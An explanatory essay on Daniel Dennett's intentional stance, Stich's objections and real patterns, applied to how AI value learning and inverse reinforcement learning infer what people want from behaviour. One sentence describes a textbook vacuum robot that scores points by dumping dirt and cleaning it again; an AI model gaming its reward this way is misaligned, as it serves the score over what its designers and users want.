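# Dennett's intentional stance: how people ascribe beliefs and desires, and what it means for teaching machines human values

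## Beliefs, desires and the problem of learning what people want

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what someone will do by treating them as a rational agent who acts on their beliefs to satisfy their desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it, but people were using it long before that. For example, if a woman wants a glass of milk and believes there is a carton in the fridge, we can predict that she will open the fridge, even if her son finished the milk at breakfast.

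People ordinarily explain an action by citing both a belief and a desire. A woman walks to the fridge because she thinks there is milk in it and she wants some. Neither explains the walk alone. If she were sure about the milk but didn't want any, she would stay at her desk, and if she badly wanted milk but knew the carton was gone, she would go to the shop. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, explain a trip to the fridge for beer in the same way. An action can also depend on more than one belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep water off and they mind getting wet, so a person who enjoys a soaking can hold the same belief about the weather and leave the umbrella at home.

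Suppose a woman who wants milk opens the fridge, wrongly believing there is a carton inside. If the milk had been there, an onlooker could have inferred her desire from the result. Instead, she ends up looking at an empty shelf, which she did not want, because her belief was false. Someone who tries to help her by going only on what she does might hold the fridge door open, which gets her no closer to having milk. Someone who has worked out that she wants milk and is wrong about where it is can tell her so, or go out and buy some.

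### Belief, desire and folk psychology

*Folk psychology* is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they think, want, feel and intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists several other names for it, including "belief-desire psychology" and "the intentional stance". These two names describe the core of the practice more than all of it, since ordinary talk about people also refers to moods, grudges and character.

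To *ascribe* a belief or desire to someone is to say that they have it, and the statement is an *ascription*. If a woman walks across the kitchen to the fridge, a full ascription must specify what kind of state she is in (she believes there is milk, rather than hoping so), what the state is about (milk, in that fridge), and how it combines with her other states to produce the walk.

A *belief*, as philosophers use the word, is a state that represents how someone takes the world to be. It can be about anything a person takes to be true, including that she has a head or that the mug is on the desk. The everyday word can mislead a little because, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out, "I believe" in many languages signals either a strong, faith-like conviction or a lack of certainty, and philosophers mean neither. People can also believe things without consciously thinking about them. The woman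 could believe there was milk just by taking it for granted and acting accordingly, without telling herself so.

A *desire* is a state that represents how someone wants the world to be. Philosophers often contrast desires with beliefs by their "direction of fit", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains as a matter of which side is supposed to match the other. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. When the woman opens the fridge and sees the bare shelf, she has to give up her belief, but her desire can stay the same, and she may now go to the shop to satisfy it.

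According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be ready to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This readiness need not lead to action. For example, someone who has run out of mangoes can crave one and still not be willing to go shopping.

The theory that wanting something is a readiness to act has known problems. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose nerves then make her serve exactly that way. She was, in a sense, ready to do it, but she did not want to. There are also apparent desires that no action could serve, such as the wish never to have been born. For reasons like these, some philosophers define desire by pleasure, or by what seems good to the person. The dispute matters to anyone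 hoping to learn what people want by watching them, because if there is more to wanting than a readiness to act, some wants may barely show in what people do.

The definition of desire also contains the word "believes". Mandelbaum and Ballarini in turn describe belief in terms of desire, saying that a belief typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, openly accepted this, writing that "ascriptions of beliefs and desires must be interdependent". He thought that three other things constrained these ascriptions: a creature's evident needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection had designed it well. It is less clear how tightly they do so, since the same walk to the fridge would also suit a woman who wanted butter and thought there was butter on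 the shelf.

### What "intentional" means

In ordinary English, an intentional act is one done on purpose. Philosophers use the word more widely, for any state of mind that is about something. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. A belief about milk, a fear of dogs and a memory of Naples are all intentional in this sense. Someone who walks to the fridge for milk does so on purpose, but their belief that the milk is there is intentional only in the philosophers' sense, because they did not form it on purpose.

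The modern use of the term "intentionality" goes back to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at some object and that no physical phenomenon is. The object need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates this by comparing kissing with loving. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived. Similarly, the woman in the kitchen can't pour milk from a carton that isn't there, but she can think about it, count on it and cross the room because of it.

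In his 1971 paper, Dennett wrote "Intentional" with a capital I to distinguish it from "on purpose", and treated Intentionality as a feature of certain ways of talking. One test he gave is whether a true sentence can become false when one name for a thing replaces another. Suppose the woman believes that her son is at school, and her son is the person who finished the milk. She does not believe that the person who finished the milk is at school, because she does not think anyone finished it. But if her son weighs forty kilos, so does the person who finished the milk, whatever anybody thinks. Unlike sentences about weight, sentences about belief depend on how the believer sees things, and a machine that has to describe people faces the same difference.

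### Three ways to predict

The 1971 paper distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, and Dennett called them stances.

- From the *physical stance*, one predicts from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, as when someone foresees that milk left by the stove will turn.
- From the *design stance*, one assumes that the thing works as its makers (or natural selection) designed it to, and so expects the light to come on when the fridge door opens, without any idea of the wiring.
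- From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires, and so expects a thirsty woman to head for the place where she thinks the milk is.

Dennett's first example of the intentional stance was a chess-playing computer, whose opponent does best by asking what move would be most sensible for the computer. Ten years later, he gave his fullest short statement of the stance in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). The paper sets out rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to ascribe to an agent (roughly, the ones it ought to have in its circumstances) and makes a bold claim about what it is to have a belief. His book *The Intentional Stance* followed in 1987.

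### Teaching a machine what someone wants

This matters to people who build AI systems because a household robot that is meant to help the woman needs some account of what she wants. *Value learning* is the project of getting an AI system to learn what people want or care about so that it can act on it. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *The Artificial Intentional Stance* that raw sensory data contain no people who want things, and that Dennett's intentional stance is how one gets from the data to a picture of the world that includes such people.

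Much of the technical work uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns to act so as to get a high score, mainly *policy* and *reward function*. A *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation. For example, the agent might walk to the fridge when it is thirsty at the desk, and pour when it is at the fridge and there is milk inside. A *reward function* represents what the agent wants by giving each outcome or action a numerical score, so a glass of milk might add 10 points and a walk across the kitchen might subtract 1.

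Usually a designer writes the reward function, and the program searches for a policy that scores well on it. The right reward function is hard to write. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns points for cleaning up dirt, and the highest-scoring policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the procedure backwards. The program infers from someone's actions which reward function they were acting on. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The program also needs to know how actions change the world. A lecture from McGill University (2024) frames the problem as whether the rewards can be recovered from a policy, or just a record of someone's actions, together with the probabilities of what each action leads to.

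Learning a reward function is worth the trouble because it transfers better to new situations than a copied policy does. *Learning from Humans*, in The Gradient, uses the example of a self-driving car. Data from human drivers are used to estimate how much each feature of a drive should count, and once the car's software has those weights, it can work out its own driving. The same applies to the kitchen example. If someone moves the fridge into the hall, a score for having milk is still valid, but a copied rule about walking to the corner by the window leads to a blank wall.

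Ng and Russell's definition includes the word "optimal", but the woman's walk was not optimal. If there were milk in the fridge, walking would earn her 10 minus 1, or 9 points, and staying put would earn 0, so she should walk. With the fridge empty, walking earns −1, so she should stay where she is. Suppose a program is given a record of her walk, along with the fact that the fridge was empty, and assumes that she acts optimally on the facts. Her liking for milk can't explain the walk, because there was no milk to get. The program must therefore infer that something the walk did bring about, such as opening the fridge or looking at a bare shelf, is worth at least 1 point to her, and a robot that acted on this inference would show her empty fridges.

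The program's arithmetic was correct, but it had no way to represent her beliefs separately from her desires, so it recorded her mistake about the milk as a preference for empty shelves.

### Two machines that make the same prediction

Suppose two machines are watching the kitchen just before the woman gets up. The first computes what light reaches her eyes, follows the signals through her nerves, and works out which muscles will contract and when. The second treats her as wanting milk and believing there is some in the fridge, and computes what a sensible person with that desire and belief would do. Both predict that she will stand up, cross the room and open the fridge door. Suppose also that both are always right, so that no test of accuracy can tell them apart.

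Then someone who would like to help her consults the machines to find out what she wants. The second machine lists milk as the thing she wants. The first has only an enormous table of nerve and muscle states, with no entry for what she wants.

The first machine could predict that she would say "milk" if somebody asked her what she wanted, and in an easy case like this one, that may be all the help anyone needs. But it would predict just as well that she would say "it's in the fridge". Both are predictions about movements of her mouth and throat, and nothing in the machine marks one sentence as a desire to satisfy and the other as a mistake to correct. A person who sorts them correctly is using the intentional stance, which is not part of the machine.

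The desire might still be in the table, for someone who knew how to look. In 1981 Dennett considered a case similar to the light-and-muscle machine, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict everything humans do by physics alone. Dennett held that the Martians would miss a perfectly objective pattern in human behaviour that shows up only from the intentional stance, which suggests there is something to find. Steiner is less hopeful about finding it by inspection. He argues in *The AI Is the Model* that no single correct set of wants comes attached to the atoms that make up a person, and that wants can be seen only by describing the atoms at a suitable level of abstraction, with no single level being the correct one. If so, a more detailed table would not help, because somebody would still have to choose how to read it.

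Nobody is going to build the light-and-muscle machine, but it is an extreme case of something people do build, a program trained to predict as accurately as it can in whatever internal terms work best. Such a program might come to represent beliefs and desires because they are useful for prediction, or it might predict well using something no human would recognise as either. Steiner proposes giving the machine the human way of reading people. Whether that is necessary depends on how a machine could predict people this well and still offer no usable account of what they want, and on what someone would have to add before a helper could look up "milk".

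## How the intentional stance produces a prediction

Someone who predicts from the intentional stance that the woman will go to the fridge is following a short procedure, usually without noticing. Dennett spelled it out in *True Believers*:

1. Decide to treat her as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs she ought to have, given her place in the world and her purpose.
3. Work out what desires she ought to have, on the same grounds.
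4. Reason from those beliefs and desires to what she ought to do.
5. Predict that she will do it.

The beliefs she ought to have are the ones a person with working eyes and memory would have in her position, and she ought to do whatever would best get her what she wants if those beliefs were true. This "ought" is not a moral one. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about her brain. When two actions look equally sensible, step 4 gives no single answer and the prediction stays vague.

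### Which beliefs to ascribe

People normally come to know about the things around them, so the predictor starts by ascribing true beliefs. The rule in *True Believers* is to ascribe every truth that the agent's experience has made available and that bears on the agent's interests. If the woman has never looked in her neighbour's fridge, the predictor ascribes her no beliefs about its contents. Anyone in a lecture room could work out the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but hardly anyone has a belief about it, because hardly anyone cares. We apply the rule strictly within those limits. If a man watched someone load a gun, few people will accept his claim that he didn't know it was loaded.

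The rule ascribes slightly too much, since people forget things, and it misses false beliefs altogether. Explaining a false belief requires a history of how the person came to hold it, and that history consists mostly of true beliefs. Dennett's example is a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a barstool. He correctly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. The woman's mistake about the milk could have a similar history. Suppose she bought a carton last night, put it in the fridge, and was upstairs while her son had breakfast. Her true beliefs about these events lead her to believe wrongly that there is still milk in the fridge. An onlooker who knows this history can predict her wasted walk, whereas one who knows only that the fridge is empty will expect her to stay at her desk.

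We hesitate to ascribe a false belief to someone without a history of how they came to hold it. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist, a colleague of Dennett's, to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. When he heard that they aren't, he swore and hung up. Dennett thought it would take "a bit of a story" to make us accept that the man had really believed they were. He guessed that his first rule covers more than nine-tenths of what anyone believes, although he doubted that anybody could find an agreed way of counting beliefs. Much of the rest consists of sophisticated beliefs that people reach by argument, and the predictor has to retrace the argument to ascribe one.

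### Which desires to ascribe

For desires, the predictor starts with a list that applies to nearly everyone: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. People stop asking "why?" once an explanation reaches one of these. For example, if a woman goes to the fridge to get milk, and she wants milk because she's thirsty, nobody goes on to ask why she would rather not be thirsty.

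The other desires come from these by way of beliefs. An agent wants what it believes is good for it and what it believes is the best means to other things it wants. The woman wants the fridge door open because she believes there is milk behind it. If she thought the milk was in the garage, she would want the garage door open instead, and once she finds out that the fridge is empty, she no longer wants it open. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do.

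### How much rationality to assume

The predictor begins by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs and none of its beliefs contradict each other. The predictor doesn't have to list the infinitely many consequences, because only a few bear on what the agent is about to do. Dennett explained in 1971 why the predictor has to start by assuming perfect rationality. Suppose we ascribe to the woman a desire for milk and a belief that it is in the fridge, but leave open whether she will put the two together. Then we can't rule out that she will look for it in the bath, so we can't use the belief and desire to predict what she will do.

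When a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information (he must not have heard, or doesn't know English) or that we misjudged how much he cares about something. We question his reasoning only after that. If our predictions keep failing, the ascriptions become so cumbersome that we drop the intentional stance and look for patterns in how the person responds, which is a kind of design stance. Dennett mentions an asylum attendant whose patient obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. Instead of reasoning with him, the attendant can presumably get him to sit down by telling him to stand.

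### A chess computer from three stances

Dennett's 1971 account of the chess-playing computer shows what each stance demands of the predictor and how it can go wrong.

An opponent who took the physical stance would trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for any person to calculate. The physical stance is useful when something simple has gone wrong. A repairer can predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in or has flood water in it, and no one could predict that from either of the other stances.

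From the design stance, the opponent predicts the program's moves by working through its instructions, at any of several levels of detail, from the parts that generate strategies down to single transistors. The prediction is correct as long as every part does its job, so the design stance fails when something breaks down, which is when the physical stance is most useful. By 1971, the best programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

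A chess player using the intentional stance predicts a computer's move by asking which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information, including any misinformation. That information can cover more than the position of the pieces. If the computer has data showing that the player can't see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, a different move may be the most rational.

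Dennett called predictions of this kind "very precarious". The opponent may be wrong about what information the computer has, or the position may offer no single best move. The opponent may also be the weaker player, as is now normal, since no human can match the strongest chess programs. And the program may contain a flaw that makes it blunder. An opponent who takes the intentional stance assumes the program is well designed and so can't foresee the blunder, much as someone who takes the design stance can't foresee a blown fuse.

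A prediction can be useful even if it doesn't identify the exact chess move. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, and the intentional stance narrows the field to those. Similarly, Dennett points out that we can be very confident a politician will side with the unions against the party in a speech, even though we can't predict every word.

The choice between stances depends on the job. Someone playing against the computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. The three do not contradict one another. The player's calculation gives the same result whether the player talks about the computer's "beliefs" or its stored information, so the player can use the method without deciding whether the computer really believes anything.

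### A mouse, a cat and some cheese

A mouse sees a cat at the hole on its left and a piece of cheese at the hole on its right. People can predict which way it will go without having read about maze experiments. We ascribe to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger, and we conclude that it will go right. To make the same prediction from the design stance, we would need to know how a mouse's brain turns sights into movements.

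The prediction relies on a little logic to get the mouse from "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" to turning right. Dennett did not suppose that mice recite logical truths. The predictor can just as well treat the second belief as a rule that takes the mouse directly from seeing the cat to keeping away.

Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner hoped to do without beliefs and desires by finding laws that connect stimuli with movements. Dennett asks us to imagine a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. Suppose the bar is then moved an inch further away. If the law were about movements, the mouse should still take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but we expect it to take a fifth step.

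He argues that a law linking the stimulus to a result, such as the bar going down, would also fail. In his example, we train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change how long a line looks. If the training had tied his choices to the true lengths, the illusion could not fool him. But we expect him to press the button under the line that looks longer, just as we expect the woman to walk to the fridge where she thinks the milk is.

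The intentional stance has limits with animals, and it would fail to predict what a deranged mouse does. If we trick a normal mouse into a stupid belief, we still explain its behaviour by that belief, but we become less willing to give such explanations as behaviour becomes less adaptable. For example, a duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, and people who say that it "believes" the thing is its mother tend to put the word in scare quotes.

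We also learn very little about how a creature works from predicting its behavior correctly. Dennett was ready to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He expected about the same from any Martians we could talk to, whatever they had in place of brains. The bet is safe because mathematicians are competent and want to be right. Winning it wouldn't show how any of them multiplies. Dennett said that a psychologist who talks of messages in the brain is taking out a loan, because he assumes that something there is intelligent enough to read them. He must eventually repay the loan by describing a mechanism.

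### Why beliefs and desires come together

So far the predictor has ascribed beliefs and desires and then predicted the action. Someone who wants to find out what a person believes or wants has to infer it from the person's actions instead, and runs into a circularity problem.

Dennett describes a man standing under a tree. This suggests that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Standing there also suggests that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes that the tree will shelter him. If we asked him whether he believes that, his "yes" would be evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. Each step assumes another belief or desire. A man who wanted to get soaked and thought that the rain fell hardest under trees would stand in the same spot.

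Dennett accepted that in any single case the evidence is conditional in this way. He thought the circle breaks in the long run, because in general people's beliefs and desires must be the ones they ought to have in their circumstances. To show how needs, regular behaviour and good design anchor the ascriptions, he described a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay but otherwise look nothing like us. If they evolved by natural selection, we can expect them to respond suitably to the more common events around them. We find out what helps and harms creatures built as they are, then estimate which goals would serve them and what information they would need. We can then ascribe beliefs and desires to them and start predicting their behaviour, revising as we go.

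These anchors are not equally strong. Needs identify only very broad desires, since water would meet the woman's need for a drink as well as milk would. Regularities help with the details. If she goes to the fridge every afternoon, pours a glass of milk and never touches the butter, she probably didn't come for butter. But regularities can't rule out that the man wants to get soaked and is wrong about trees, as long as he is wrong about them every time it rains, and there are proofs that behaviour alone doesn't determine desires. We discount this explanation because we assume good design, which means that creatures like us don't usually go through life with perverse wishes and false beliefs that happen to cancel out. Dennett's answer therefore depends mostly on rationality, the same assumption that the predictor made in step 1.

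### What speech adds

Asking the man about the tree did not break the circle, but speech does let the predictor ascribe more specific desires than behaviour alone would allow. In *True Believers* someone orders "a two-egg mushroom omelet", with French bread and butter and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could have ascribed a desire that specific by watching the customer eat, and Dennett wondered how a creature without language could come to have one at all.

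Words can also make a desire look more exact than it was. To get what we want, we often have to name it, and we often can't name it without being more specific than we need to be. The customer who ordered two eggs might have been just as happy with three, but now he has a reason to want two, if only because he likes to keep to what he has said. Dennett's other example is a diner who asks for baked beans, and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" The question is absurd because the diner never wanted a particular number, but he could answer it, and his answer would then count as something he wanted. A helper that learns desires from what people say will learn much of this false precision along with their real desires.

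Speech raises a harder problem for the assumption of rationality. According to the 1971 paper, ascribing beliefs to people who talk depends on their beliefs being mostly true and on their mostly believing what they say they believe. These two conditions usually agree, but they conflict when someone sincerely says contradictory things. We can insist that the speaker is rational and reply, "You can't mean that," or we can take the speaker's word and ascribe a contradictory set of beliefs. Dennett found neither option stable and concluded that the intentional stance cannot coherently describe such a case.

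### Stich's objection from irrationality

If the intentional stance gives no coherent way to describe irrational people, that is a serious problem, because irrationality is common. The American philosopher Stephen Stich pressed this point in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011; first published in 1981), using the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends the craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and the astronaut made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid through the window but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but someone who must treat the astronaut as ideally rational cannot use either, because an ideal reasoner never miscalculates or overlooks what it knows.

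The rule of ascribing the desires an agent ought to have also leaves out some desires that people do have. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he sees a bar by the checkout, buys it and eats it. Brown dislikes hot weather, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. Smith's desire is irrational. Brown's isn't exactly irrational, but it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want the spider. Stich also doubted that anyone knows what the rule means in general, for beliefs or desires. He asked whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or just that there is food there, and whether frogs, or people, ought to want as many offspring as possible.

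Stich found two answers to irrationality in Dennett's writings, which he called the hard line and the soft line. The hard line keeps perfect rationality as the standard and holds that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires breaks down where people fall too far short of it. Stich thought this was plainly false of how we treat familiar mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he first supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. This contradicts the order of revision in the 1971 paper, where doubts about someone's reasoning come last. Stich adds that it would be strange if psychologists who study errors in reasoning were talking nonsense whenever they described their subjects' beliefs.

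Stich argued that evolution need not close the gap by making us nearly rational, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs, but it may do very well if there is plenty else to eat. A way of thinking can also be bad logic and still give mostly correct answers in its usual setting. An animal can therefore be well designed for survival without reasoning well, which weakens the appeal to evolution on which Dennett's answer to the circle most depended.

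The soft line relaxes the standard of rationality. On this view, we model imperfect agents with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and use whichever model best predicts the person. Stich preferred this, but he wanted to drop the ideal altogether and said that we measure other people against ourselves. He illustrated this with two characters. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data logically implied danger, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months later, so we excuse him. Otto had memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He was paying attention and saw it flash, but says it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We don't excuse Otto, and we start looking for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they knew, but we can imagine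 ourselves failing as Oscar did.

### How much Dennett's reply secures

Dennett (1981) drew on both lines in his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves*. Someone who seems irrational may fall slightly short of the ideal, or may be rational by a less demanding standard than perfect consistency. He had already made part of the concession in other work that Stich quotes, where he granted that we correct our ascriptions with rules of thumb learned from experience. A chess player, for example, can predict a lapse of attention ("He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen"). But Dennett insisted that these rules rest on a framework of rationality, and that a rigorous version of them would belong to the design or physical stance.

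The intentional stance remains useful if we treat people as nearly rational. The astronaut wanted to stay alive, knew roughly where he was and was trying to find the right setting. The stance correctly ascribes all of this to him and fails only to predict that he would get the number wrong. Such errors are exceptions, because most of what people do in a day is sensible.

The less demanding standard easily accounts for Oscar, since no reasonable standard requires an engineer to believe the consequences of an unproved theorem. Applying it more widely is risky for Dennett, because the assumption of rationality was meant to rule out some predictions, and a standard loosened to fit whatever people do cannot rule out any. He made much the same complaint in 1971, when he compared permitting a certain level of error in belief to adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal as long as it contains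 no more than a fixed number of illegal moves. To loosen the standard and still rule out some predictions, the predictor has to know which mistakes people actually make. That knowledge may come from experience of people, as Dennett held, or from a sense of what we might get wrong ourselves, as Stich held, but in either case it does not follow from the idea of a rational agent.

Three explanations fit the change that the boy at the lemonade stand gave his customer: he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, he wants to keep two cents, or he subtracted badly. Someone who wants to help him needs to know which is right, because he needs a lesson about coins in the first case, a talking-to in the second, and practice with sums in the third. A predictor who assumes the boy is perfectly rational can consider only the first two explanations. The predictor can consider the third once someone points out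 that children often subtract badly.

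## What makes an ascription correct

Suppose two people disagree about the boy at the lemonade stand. One says that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, the other that he is bad at sums. Dennett described two common views of what would make one of them right. On one view, a belief is a state of the brain, and having it is as plain a fact as having a virus. If we knew enough physiology, we could find out whether you believe there is milk in the fridge by examining your brain, even if you refused to talk. On the other view, ascribing a belief is more like saying that someone has style, a judgment that depends on the speaker's interests.

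Dennett held that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can see only from the intentional stance and confirm only by checking how well the stance's predictions turn out. He thought that to be a believer is just to behave in ways we can predict reliably and extensively from that stance. In his view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is just to be such a believer and for that belief to appear in the interpretation that best predicts your behavior.

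Dennett compared the intentional stance to astrology to show that belief isn't a matter of taste. Anybody can try to predict people from their dates of birth, but the astrologer doesn't decide whether the predictions come true. As far as we know, they come true only by luck or because they are vague. If they did work on some people, that would be a fact about those people, and we would want to know why. Similarly, a neighbour may refuse to think of the woman in the kitchen as wanting milk, but anyone who did would have predicted her walk to the fridge.

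### The lectern and the thermostat

This definition seems to count too many things as believers. A gardener in a place with late spring storms does well to plant apple trees that are "cautious about concluding" that spring has come. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a second-best path, which was sound advice for protecting a water pump. Even a lectern seems to qualify. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it stays put, because a rational agent with that belief and desire would do so.

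Dennett excluded the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the stance. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. With a chess computer, we work out the sensible move first and then find out whether the computer makes it. We can also make only one prediction about the lectern, however often we repeat it, whereas a person's beliefs and desires let us predict thousands of different things.

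A thermostat just about qualifies as having beliefs. We might grant it half a dozen, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes something is too much one way or the other, and that it does a certain thing in response.

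Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. We give it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. We teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose the boiler's fuel, order that fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. If we moved the improved thermostat to a train, it would notice the change, and its internal states would change too. Eventually only one interpretation of those states is workable, although others remain possible in principle. Dennett said that the device then has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

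A definition based only on behaviour therefore still requires a complicated internal mechanism, because nothing simpler could behave in such varied ways. Dennett thought we should ascribe beliefs before looking for representations. We first find that the stance works on something, and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, based on how they guide its behaviour.

### What the Martians miss

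An engineer can fully understand a simple thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. If we ascribe beliefs only because we find a mechanism hard to follow, then a cleverer observer could do without ascribing them to people. Robert Nozick raised this objection with imagined Martians, to whom we are as simple as thermostats. They can follow Wall Street particle by particle and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without ascribing a belief to anyone. It seems to follow that we are believers only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

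Dennett replied with the case of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, and another broker could have placed the order, with nearly the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. Dennett compared this to thinking that an engine needs one particular spark plug, when many different devices would do the same job in the same socket. Someone who thinks so hasn't understood the engine.

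The Martians have all the facts about particular movements, and they could also calculate what would happen if the broker used his other hand. They could correctly predict the result of each of a million ways of placing the order. But the movements have little in common physically, so the Martians would have no way to say that in every case somebody orders 500 shares. A Martian who wanted to help the broker when his phone went dead would need to know this to see that lending him another phone would help, since moving his fingers in the predicted way would no longer place the order.

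The second half of the story is a contest between a Martian and a human. They both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks someone she calls "dear" whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate much more, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how anyone could know without those calculations that the person who got out to buy the bottle would get back in.

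The human can ignore the junction because Mr Gardner will cope with whatever happens there. If a road is closed, he will take another, and if one shop has no wine, he will probably try the next. The particles would end up on the drive by any of a vast number of routes because he wants to get home with a bottle. A Martian who traces only the route he takes does not learn why so many others would have ended in the same place.

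Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. The Martian makes a bet with the human, so it must treat the human as someone who believes things and wants to win. It is odd that the Martian can see this pattern in one human but sees the others as mere particles. Dennett suggested disguising the human as a Martian, but he also concluded that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves and each other. The Martians must therefore have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they never apply them to us. When he gave the lecture in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could also predict the human's prediction by calculating the movements of the human's body. Dennett agreed, but answered that although the calculation would produce the human's correct sentence, the Martian would have no idea how a creature that knew so little about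 the car had arrived at it.

Dennett (1992) made the same point without the Martians in *Two Black Boxes*. A long copper wire connects two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* always makes a green light flash. Scientists try this billions of times and find no exceptions. Button *a* makes the first box send a statement that it has stored as true, and button *b* makes it send one that it has stored as false. The second box checks each statement against its own stored information, then flashes red if the statement is true and green if it is false. The statements keep changing, so the signals on the wire do too. Someone who traced every signal through the circuits could predict every flash and still be unable to explain why *a* always leads to red.

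### When a pattern is real

The reply to Nozick relies on the idea of a real pattern, which the 1981 paper left undefined. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defines data as having a pattern if they can be described in less space than it takes to list them item by item, even if nobody has found the shorter description. Dennett took this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself.

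Dennett illustrated the definition with six pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, so that a clean picture would show five black bars. It also added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits. Identifying one of the 900 dots takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90, and the rule is short.

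With more noise, the saving shrinks. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the wrong ones by number would take over 2,000 bits, more than sending the whole picture. An efficient code can still specify the 225 errors in about 730 bits, so the bars remain a real pattern. At 50 per cent noise, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing about the bars saves nothing. One of Dennett's pictures had this much noise and no longer contained the bars, even though the same program had made it, with bars in its instructions.

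A real pattern need not be visible to us. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would notice the bars, but the data would be just as compressible. Dennett also pointed out that we can transmit a picture by sending a single letter, such as "A", only if the receiver already has the picture under that name. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

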